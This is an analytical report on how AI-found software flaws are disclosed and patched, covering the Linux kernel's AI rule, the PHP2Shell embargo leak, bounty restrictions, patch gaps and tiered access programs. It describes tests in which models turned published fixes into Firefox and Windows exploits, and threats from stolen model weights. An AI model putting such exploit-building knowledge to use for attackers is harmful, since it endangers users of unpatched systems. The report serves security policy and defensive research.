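Anthropic has kept the 90-day limit for flaws its models find. Keeping it was easier to justify in April, when few outsiders had a model as good as Mythos Preview, than in late November. By then OpenAI was selling its highest-rated models to ordinary subscribers, and other people had probably become more likely to find the same flaws.

Google's Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 for users to install the fix. In a trial that began in July 2025, it also announces who received the report, which product has the flaw and when the deadline falls, all within about a week of reporting the flaw. This warns companies that build the product into their own that a fix is coming. Project Zero withholds the technical details, but someone with a strong model can still learn from the notice which product to search. Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that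 AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

The Linux kernel project has gone much further. Its documentation page *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because other researchers so often find the same bug that day. The finder describes the bug openly but withholds the reproducer, the input or program that triggers it, unless a maintainer asks for it privately. The rule arrived with version 7.1 of the kernel, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. It extends an exception in the earlier kernel documentation, which allowed public reports of bugs that anyone could find with a widely available scanning tool.

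For other bugs, the reporter or an affected company can ask the kernel's developers to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This embargo gives companies time to test the fix and prepare a large rollout.

Linus Torvalds proposed the AI rule on the kernel's mailing list, reasoning that a bug someone finds with "more or less standard AI tools" is not a secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman agreed after two months of duplicate reports. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that few people have found such a bug, even if anyone could, and that a public report draws attention to it. He pointed to Dirty Frag, a bug that got its own website before it had a patch or a CVE number. He also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program has a finite number of bugs.

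Torvalds' argument is about standard tools, but the written rule covers every kind of AI. If only a restricted model can find a flaw, duplicate reports on the same day are unlikely, and a public report would reveal the flaw to attackers who have no comparable model. The rule therefore suits flaws found with popular models better than those Mythos Preview found in April. However, a finder may not know whether a popular model would also have found the flaw.

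### Coordination without secrecy

The same dispute arose in the oss-security discussion. Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, was tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found with language models. Bachmeyer (2026) supported him in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, arguing that secrecy slows the work and that a maintainer can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet about the result. ROI AI, the company that had seen few duplicates, replied that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones add pressure and help attackers.

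ROI AI saw duplicate reports as a sign of which flaws to fix first, while Bachmeyer saw them as a sign that a flaw is easy to find and the embargo should end. A maintainer could reasonably prioritize fixing a flaw and end its embargo for the same reason.

Bagnall suggested that fixes might still need coordination even if the flaw is no longer secret. Language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so if one supplier releases a fix a week before the others, attackers can use that fix to attack the others' customers. Releasing all the fixes together avoids this. He thought the best process might depend on how people install the software. Some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades of OpenStack, a cloud platform, while their own workstations update curl automatically. People who get curl updates automatically are harmed little by a short embargo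 or none, but OpenStack's users need more warning.

### The PHP embargo

In October 2026 an embargo on two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, broke down in public. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about them since at least 2024. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026), every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the Foundation later blamed the delay on how its security team made decisions and on a lack of resources.

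OpenAI's account appears in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July, at the Foundation's request, as part of Patch the Planet. On 11 August one of its researchers, using OpenAI's tools, found a flaw that attackers could exploit, and OpenAI's own researchers did so the same day. A third firm, Wiz, reported a flaw on 24 August, according to Hindustan Times' *Security flaws in PHP programming language sparks worldwide concerns*. Three teams had reported exploitable flaws in less than two weeks, after two years in which nobody is known to have worked out an attack.

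Accounts differ on how much the three reports overlapped. Tom's Hardware describes Wiz's flaw as an additional one, but The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays an article in *WIRED*, reports that OpenAI and Wiz each found the flaws independently after Calif. Calif was working in OpenAI's programme with OpenAI's tools, so those two teams were not entirely separate. The Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told *WIRED* that the problem had gone unaddressed because no human attacker could use it.

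The fix required major changes to PHP's engine, and OpenAI spent two months coordinating maintainers, security companies and government agencies. They planned to release the fix on 22 October, but on 17 October someone tried to exploit the flaw, PHP2Shell, on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy machines used to observe attackers. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon as saying it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaw. The attacker may have found it independently or heard about it from someone in the coalition.

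The news began to spread on 20 October. A self-employed consultant posted the two CVE numbers on Hacker News after a contact said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Other leaks were already circulating. The security company Chainguard then released its fix more than six hours early. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, citing an article in Politico, reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he believed attackers were already trying to use the flaws, but others in the group disputed this.

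PHP's maintainers brought the official release forward to 21 October. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night. Many owners shut their sites down while they updated, and the British government took 32 services offline.

The damage seems to have been small relative to the number of attempts. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Exploiting the flaws on a live site proved harder than in a demonstration. But break-ins often go undetected for months, and Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* warns that many machines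 run old versions of PHP that may never get a fix.

The PHP flaws are a difficult case for both sides of the oss-security debate. Under the kernel's rule, the finders would have described the flaws publicly in August, and most of the world's websites might have waited weeks for a fix. With the embargo, official patches were ready before attacks became heavy, and Cloudflare's filters were working about nine hours before the announcement. But the first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on day 67 of the 71-day embargo, so secrecy failed before the work was finished.

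Warning more organisations in advance can protect more users on the day a flaw is publicly disclosed, but it also makes an early leak more likely. If 50 organisations receive a warning and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%.

### Numbers, proof and payment

When several people report the same flaw, a maintainer has to notice that the reports match. CVE numbers help only after someone has issued them. A separate team issues them for the Linux kernel, and the kernel's security team doesn't require them because waiting for one can delay a fix. Matching reports is hard at the volumes projects now receive. OpenSSL's security inbox now gets about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

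Many projects and bounty programmes now demand more proof. The kernel's developers want a reproducer with every security report. If the reporter used AI, they also ask that person to test the reproducer and propose a tested fix. A maintainer can run a reproducer before reading pages of explanation. If one fix stops two reproducers, the two reports may well describe the same flaw.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, list other restrictions that bounty programmes have introduced:

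- GitHub has required a working demonstration of each bug since May 2026.
- Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment.
- Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.
- Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk, after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks.
- The Node.js programme blocks newcomers who have no record of valid reports.

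Some programmes have stopped accepting reports. Google closed its bounty for open-source software to new submissions on 1 October and will reconsider it in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

These rules save maintainers' time, but attackers don't have to follow them. Oyama and colleagues modelled the effect as a race between honest experts and attackers to find the same severe flaws. An expert joins only if the expected payoff covers the cost of taking part, so stricter rules reduce the number of experts, from about 26 to nine in the main example. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by about 9%, mostly because attackers find more flaws first. If reading reports is expensive enough, the company saves more on that work than it loses to attackers.

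The numbers come from a calibrated model, and nobody has measured the effect on real attacks. Even so, in the model the rules are a risk for companies with the most to lose from a break-in, because those companies need a heavier load of reports before the rules do more good than harm. Proof requirements can also exclude good reports. When GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys, its reports were closed without payment because it would not provide proof that amounted to an attack. With fewer honest searchers, the overlap (f) is lower, and a thief with stolen weights has more flaws that nobody else has reported.

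### Clearing houses for flaws

Governments and companies have begun setting up shared organisations to receive reports, match them and arrange fixes. The White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026, promising a clearing house for flaws in open-source software and American critical infrastructure. It relies on the federal government's "existing authorities", and the administration did not say it needed a new law. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the project should involve the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies.

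The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced Akrites at the end of June. Akrites plans to have a shared team that helps maintainers fix flaws and a standard process for confidential disclosure. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Cisco. It is meant to collect findings from many other programmes, so that maintainers can deal with one organisation instead of a dozen. Neither Gold Eagle nor Akrites appears to have published counts of the flaws it has helped to fix.

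Two commercial programmes overlap with them. Red Hat and its parent IBM have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which fixes flaws in the exact versions of open-source packages that large customers run. Chainguard's Athena pools its members' findings, patches the flaws privately and gives members repaired copies before disclosure, while security companies in the group add temporary protections. Lorenc said in early July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them high or critical in severity. He did not say how many had been fixed in the official software, which is where non-members need the fixes.

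Private repairs leave non-members exposed for longer than members. They also let each member learn about the flaw by comparing the repaired copy with the unrepaired one. The arrangement depends on every member keeping the secret, and Chainguard's early release of the PHP fix showed that even an organiser may decide to break an embargo.

### What secrecy gives a thief

A clearing house that holds thousands of reports of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for attackers. Sistany made this point about a single company's list, and a shared store would cover many companies and projects. Stricter proof requirements make such a store more useful to a thief, because each report comes with a tested way to trigger the flaw.

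Anthropic has a backlog of more than 4,000 reports of unpatched flaws. The hashes it publishes don't reveal the details, but the details still have to be stored somewhere until the fixes are released.

A long embargo also helps a thief who has no access to these records but has a model as good as the defenders'. A flaw under embargo counts towards f, because defenders have found it, but it adds nothing to p until a fix exists. If the overlap is in the range Galea Curmi and Wilde measured, one scan with the same model gives the thief roughly 50 to 90% of the flaws that defenders are keeping secret. Until the fixes arrive, finding the flaws first protects users only where someone has added temporary filters or other safeguards.

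Publishing the flaws early would reduce the advantage of stealing the weights, since every attacker could then use those flaws, but it would also make users less safe until the fixes arrived. Defenders gain more by shortening the time between report and fix. Bachmeyer hopes to do this by working in public, and Akrites by providing more people.

Until maintainers can work faster, someone has to store the backlog of reports. Anthropic can send reports at the pace each project can handle, which keeps more of the details on its own computers, or send them all at once, which leaves copies with hundreds of projects, some run by one volunteer with an ordinary mailbox. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers who receive a report by email to move it to GitHub's private reporting tool, if they have it enabled, so that the discussion and the patch stay in one private place.

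## How long fixes take to reach machines, and whether attackers get there first

An embargo protects users only while the flaw stays secret, and publishing a fix reveals the flaw. Open-source maintainers often publish a fix before anyone can install it, because they put the corrected code in a public repository first and release it to users later. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap. The patch adoption lag is the part of this gap that follows the release.

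### From the maintainer's code to a running machine

Even well-run projects take time to release a fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 18 Firefox fixes, the median time between a fix appearing in the public code and the release that contained it was 19 days. Mozilla has since begun releasing its small updates between major versions roughly weekly instead of monthly.

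Many projects also support several versions at once. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) explains that developers typically keep a separate branch of the code for each older version, copy security fixes into it (known as backporting), and release corrected versions at regular intervals.

Sometimes maintainers fix a flaw in the main branch, where they develop new versions, but nobody copies the fix to the latest release. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviews Nisimi, a researcher at the cloud security company Orca Security, who has found this problem in many well-known projects and calls it a backport gap. A user who installs every update on the day it appears still has the flaw, and an attacker can learn about it from the project's public history.

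Nisimi says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. They missed the backport because the work is mostly manual, since only they know which versions they still support, and because small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects have a label that should trigger the backport automatically, but people forget to apply it or the automation fails. Nisimi puts his findings "in the thousands", but that number comes from automated scanning, and he doesn't say how many of the gaps he has confirmed or how many an attacker could use.

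Backport gaps can make repair counts misleading. If a programme counts a flaw as patched once the fix is in the main branch, p (the share of found flaws with a working fix) rises, but a (the share of installations with the fix) stays at zero until a release includes it.

Many machines get open-source code as part of something larger, such as a Linux distribution or a commercial product, and each supplier has to add the fix to its own version. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes a study in which the security company Tuskira followed the flaws Anthropic had reported by May. A single flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick can affect 18 or more packages downstream. Most companies begin serious work on a flaw only when a public advisory appears, and their scanners can't flag it until the scanner's supplier updates its data.

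Companies then test the fix, which commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages and longer for embedded, cryptographic or regulated software. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between someone privately reporting a flaw and a company installing the fix. It calls this a structural estimate, which presumably means it added up typical delays rather than tracking individual fixes.

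Fixes need testing because they can break working software. A stricter check on input can reject data that used to work, and updating one library can force changes to several others. The Linux Foundation asked 308 people who work on security why they put fixes off. The most common answer was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%), according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a guest post by the head of a company that sponsored the survey. Among the 30% of teams with a group or role dedicated to AI security threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. These figures imply that about 29% of all teams did so.

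Updating immediately also has a risk. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* warns that a library released less than a day ago may contain malicious code, as happened in several large attacks over the past year. Half of the organisations in its data were using libraries within a day of release. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice a malicious release, but also gives attackers time to exploit the flaw that the update fixes.

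### How many machines have the fix

Owners are slow to install fixes even when they know that attackers are using a flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The share of machines with the fixes could be much higher, because a company that has updated 99 of its 100 machines still hasn't fully remediated the flaw.

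Older studies counted the machines that got a fix. Half of the vulnerable machines got one within 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones, according to a study of 8.4 million machines by Nappa and colleagues (2015), cited by Lbath and colleagues. Kotzias and colleagues (2019) found that fixes for client software, such as browsers and document readers, took more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

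These half-lives give a rough idea of how many machines an attacker can still reach. Suppose the same fraction of the remaining machines gets the fix each day. If h is the number of days in which half of the machines get it, the share still exposed after t days is:

2^(−t/h)

| Days after release | Exposed with a 27-day half-life | Exposed with a 41-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
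| 7 | 84% | 89% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |
| 180 | 1% | 5% |

The formula is probably too optimistic about the last machines to get the fix. It predicts that 90% of machines will have it after 90 days with silent updates and 136 days with manual ones, but Kotzias and colleagues found that companies can take more than 180 days to reach 90%. Some owners install fixes within days and others hardly ever do, so the machines still unpatched after three months mostly belong to slow owners.

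Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021, is an extreme example. Orca Security reported in 2026 that 46.2% of organisations were still exposed to it. The share of machines exposed was probably lower, because one forgotten server may be enough for an organisation to count as exposed. If a company has 1,000 machines and each independently has a 99.9% chance of having the fix, the chance that at least one lacks it is about 63%.

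Companies can reduce the danger faster than the average suggests if they update the most exposed machines first. In an example from Tuskira, a critical flaw in the web server nginx seems to affect 1,200 of a company's installations. Most of them either don't use the faulty feature or can't be reached by outsiders, and only three are open to the internet without a login or a protective filter. Fixing those three on the first day would raise the share of installations fixed by only a quarter of a percentage point, but would close the easiest ways in. An intruder who already had access to the network might still be able to exploit some of the others.

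### Why a published fix helps the holder of a capable model

To find a zero-day, an attacker has to search a large program and may find nothing. A published fix removes most of that work because it confirms that a flaw existed and shows roughly where. The attacker still has to build an exploit, which used to take specialists so long that many users had updated before it was ready. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

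The sooner an attacker has a working exploit, the more machines are still unpatched. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 27 days, an exploit that is ready after a day works on 97% of machines, about twice as many as one that takes a month. Speed matters even more against owners who update quickly. If a company installs a fix on 90% of its machines within a week, at a constant rate, an exploit that takes a day works on about 72% of them, while one that takes a month works on almost none.

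Published fixes also reveal flaws to a thief that the stolen model would not have found. In the Windows test by Kim and colleagues, the models had missed 170 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed, and a thief could have studied those as soon as the fixes came out. The formula for the usable share counts only flaws on the thief's own list, so it leaves these out.

### Experiments with exploits for fixed flaws

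Xiao and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, measured how quickly AI models can turn fixes into exploits. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The model triggered the flaw in 14 cases and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the public models they tested, wrote two exploits. If someone had run Mythos Preview as soon as the first of these fixes was public, they would have had an exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected browser.

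Windows was harder, because Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code. The researchers chose 21 fixes for the Windows kernel that Microsoft had released after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours. For eight of them, it built a full exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. None of the public models built a full exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close.

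The researchers compared this speed with that of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the devices received the update.

Microsoft also tells its customers how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which helps them decide which fixes to install first. It had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Microsoft based its ratings on what human experts can do, so they may not reliably predict which flaws a thief with such a model would attack.

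Both tests left out much of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own and didn't have to get past the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

In October the research organisation Epoch AI tested a more complete attack with GLM 5.3, the open-weight model from Z.ai. Ament and colleagues gave the model the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and the goal was to build a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions it tried, for about $1,000 each. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), these were all the versions current at any time between 17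 September and 26 October. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until users have them, but the model worked out which changes were security fixes and needed no help after its first instructions.

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop. Besides the published fixes, GLM 5.3 needed an unpublished flaw to escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays a page, and it found the same one every time. It had the same goal and searched similar code in all six attempts, so they can't be used to estimate how often separate searches find the same flaw in general. But a defender who had run GLM 5.3 in this way would probably have found that flaw too. Mozilla fixed it in version 159.0 on 27 October, so these attacks no longer work on an updated browser.

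The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Better models might still succeed, but the failure suggests that the Firefox result may not apply to every well-maintained browser. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has exploited Chrome under easier conditions. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and pointed it to another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into an exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

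The newest models turn a larger share of flaws into exploits. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 (55%) of the 1,724 Linux kernel flaws it had triggered, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, and 360 of the 948 were already known. An attacker would need an account on the machine to use these exploits.

On 29 October Mozilla said it plans to make such attacks harder by staggering some fixes, so that those for different layers of protection are not exposed at the same time (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). An attacker who learns about one flaw from its fix would then have fewer clues to the next flaw needed for a full attack. Mozilla already withholds some of the tests that come with a fix until users have the update, because a test can show how to trigger the flaw.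 Delivering fixes before their code is public would be a stronger measure, but Lbath and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem.

Some attacks of this kind don't require stolen weights, since anyone can download GLM 5.3. But in June, Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits and the best public Claude model built none. Someone with stolen Mythos Preview weights at the time could have attacked machines that hadn't installed the relevant fixes, while someone using the public models would probably have failed.

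### Whether attacks have become faster

If exploits now take hours, attacks should follow fixes sooner than they used to. Four public records bear on this, and they don't agree.

| Record | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE entry to listing as exploited, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
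| Public exploit code | Median time from CVE entry to first public exploit | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, 5 days in 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE entry to confirmed exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |

Mandiant's figures show the largest change, but most of it came before AI could have caused it. Lbath and colleagues point out that the mean had fallen to five days by 2023, when no LLM-based system was yet finding flaws in real software. The negative figure means that, on average, attackers exploited flaws a week before the patch came out.

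A negative mean has to come from zero-days, because even an exploit built instantly from a patch would give a time of zero. For example, if attackers exploit two flaws 40 days before the patches and three others 15 days after, the mean is −7 days. The mean would fall further if attackers used more zero-days, even if they took just as long as before to exploit a published fix.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities when it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues found no trend in how soon CISA lists flaws, or in the share of catalogue entries listed on or before the day the CVE entry appears, which ranged from 24 to 30%. But the first attack may have come much earlier than the listing. The researchers also needed time to see which flaws CISA would list, so their data for 2026 end with CVE entries from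 mid-July, before Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that the median time to exploitation had fallen by a third. This is consistent with the flat record from CISA's catalogue, because the CISA measure excludes flaws that took longer than 90 days to be exploited. If VulnCheck's median was 120 days, more than half of the flaws it tracked would be excluded. The median may also have fallen without attackers getting faster. If they exploit old and new flaws at the same rates as before, but the number of new flaws rises by half, a larger share of the flaws they exploit will be recent and the median will fall.

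VulnCheck's other figures show little acceleration. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The article treats these numbers as comparable, so the earlier ones presumably also cover half a year. If they covered a full year, the rate would have roughly doubled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%.

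VulnCheck also counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. The list came partly from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had produced 126 published CVE entries. Attackers had exploited one of those.

This count shows whether attackers use the flaws that defenders find with AI, but it shows little about attackers' own use of AI. VulnCheck doesn't include a flaw among the 14 if a person found and reported it, even if a criminal then uses a model to exploit it. A flaw that a spy finds with a stolen model and keeps secret never gets a CVE entry. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* adds that the large programmes ran for only part of the period, since Glasswing began in April and similar efforts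 at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May.

### Two explanations for the calm

Attackers may have gained little because defenders have kept up. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, published flaws rose by 45% but exploited flaws by only 10%, according to The Next Web. Software makers find many of the new flaws in their own code and have a fix ready when they publish them. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck report, concluded that the models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. This view fits the steady time from report to fix, and Mosk's finding that the early-access companies' flaws were less often already being exploited when they became public.

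Finding more flaws protects users only if defenders fix them and users install the fixes. Most of the flaws that outside finders reported in bulk remain unfixed, and organisations fully remediated only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. If the unfixed flaws haven't led to more attacks, something other than fixes must be holding attackers back.

The other explanation is that attackers haven't yet used such models at scale, or have used them in ways the records don't capture. Lbath and colleagues say the records can't yet show which explanation is right. They note that attackers have used AI agents in several confirmed incidents, but nobody has attributed a measurable share of break-ins to these agents. A September report from Gambit Security, which they cite, describes AI agents breaking into hundreds of online shops for $25 each.

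The lack of a surge is roughly what one would expect if restricting Mythos Preview had worked. VulnCheck's data end in June and the CISA data in mid-July. During those months, few people outside Anthropic's programme could use the model, and no comparable open-weight model existed. The data don't show what would have happened if somebody had stolen the weights.

Many criminals may also not have needed new exploits. Someone who can still break into companies through Log4Shell gains little by paying $2,000 for an exploit of last week's flaw. Exploiting vulnerabilities was already becoming a more common way to break in before these models spread. Verizon's 2026 report, published in May, found exploited vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, according to the blog Hive Security, up from 20% in the 2025 edition.

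When a flaw that affects most of the world's websites becomes public, attacks can begin within minutes, even though the typical flaw attracts no attackers. In the PHP case, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the 45 minutes after the announcement. One case can't change a yearly median, and few of those attempts are known to have succeeded.

Secret use of a stolen model would be the hardest use to detect in these records. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public. If someone had started using a zero-day on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the flaw stayed secret for the average time, it would not appear in the records until mid-February 2027. An intelligence service would also use such flaws against only a few carefully chosen targets. Even if it broke into five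 ministries with five different flaws, it would add at most five entries to a catalogue that grows by hundreds every year.

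## Which defenders and which software are left out

An attacker can choose which programs to attack, so the average share of flaws that still work can make defenders look safer than they are. Suppose a city's offices, clinics and water company run 100 programs, and a stolen model would find ten flaws in each. Defenders have scanned and repaired 90 of the programs, leaving 5% of their flaws usable, but nobody has scanned the other ten. Although only 14.5% of the flaws across all 100 programs still work, a thief who attacks the ten unscanned programs can use all 100 flaws in them. If defenders cut the 5% to 1%, the average falls to 10.9%, but this thief can still use the same 100 flaws.

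A thief's choice of targets depends on what the thief wants. A criminal who wants money can move to another victim, while a spy who wants one ministry's files has to attack that ministry but can still pick the weakest program it runs.

### Organisations with little money or few experts

CSIS expects better security to spread slowly among small and medium-sized firms, open-source projects, power plants and water utilities, because they often lack money, urgency and technical expertise.

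Most small firms don't write their own software, so they don't all need a flaw-finding model. When Microsoft scans and repairs Windows, a dental practice benefits by installing the update. CSIS says a small firm that moves its data to a large cloud service can expect the same standard of defence there as a big corporation, although the small firm's connection to the service may remain a weak point.

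Local utilities are harder to protect. They often run old industrial control systems, and CSIS warns that upgrading these will be expensive and will sometimes require a site-specific solution. State attackers have already treated such utilities as easy targets.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners and added about 150 in June, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people each. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a few accounts. But an attack on a regional hospital would affect far fewer people, so the hospital would benefit only if the makers of its software were partners. Glasswing's partners were also at most about 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic expected to need such tools.

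Volunteer projects have received some money. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The Atlantic Council describes another $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers sort the reports they receive and fix the flaws. Most of this support is in credits, which pay for running a model, but many maintainers mainly lack time.

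### Software that few people can repair

Some software stays exposed even when its users have money and good models, because they can't change the program themselves.

| Type of software | Who can repair it | What defenders often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Closed products | Only the vendor | Customers have no source code to scan |
| Industrial and embedded devices | The manufacturer writes the fix, and the owner installs it | A convenient time to stop the equipment |
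| Abandoned programs | Usually nobody | A maintainer to release a fix |
| Software written for one customer | The customer or its contractor | Outside researchers with a reason to look |

A hospital that licenses a closed patient-records system depends on the vendor to search it for flaws. Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, checks code that the customer owns, and the hospital doesn't own this code. A thief of model weights can study the finished product without the vendor's help, as the models did in the Windows test by Kim and colleagues.

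Software written for one customer is different because the owner usually has the source code or can ask the contractor for it. Anthropic lets any user search their own source code for flaws with its generally available models, without special approval. The thief may not have a copy of the program, which makes it harder to search for flaws. The owner can lose this advantage by never scanning the code or by losing touch with the people who know how to change it.

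### What the access rules require

Since October, defenders have been able to apply to use Anthropic's strongest models without joining Glasswing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, each of which includes recent Mythos models with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers face. Glasswing's members are moving to the top tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
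|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

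An open-source maintainer with a paid Claude plan and a government identity document can apply for Defense Access. This is a large change from April, when only Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview.

The higher tiers have much stricter requirements. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must confirm that they carry out background checks, control their staff's devices and use phishing-resistant logins. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a capable new firm could fail to qualify.

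Applicants to the programme need a paid plan or a billing account and must pay for heavy use, although an earlier version of its page described it as free. After the launch credits ran out, Glasswing's partners paid $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, plus a charge for input. At that price, the 36 million tokens each model could write in the Windows test would cost $4,500. That is a small expense for a large company but might be more than a volunteer can pay.

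OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. It now runs the programme as the Blue and Red tiers of Daybreak.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, which matters most for the newest models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer security requests only for organisations with Red approval. Users with only Blue approval get the same safeguards as any other customer. GPT-6 Astra has the same restriction, except that Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation can also get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to any tier.

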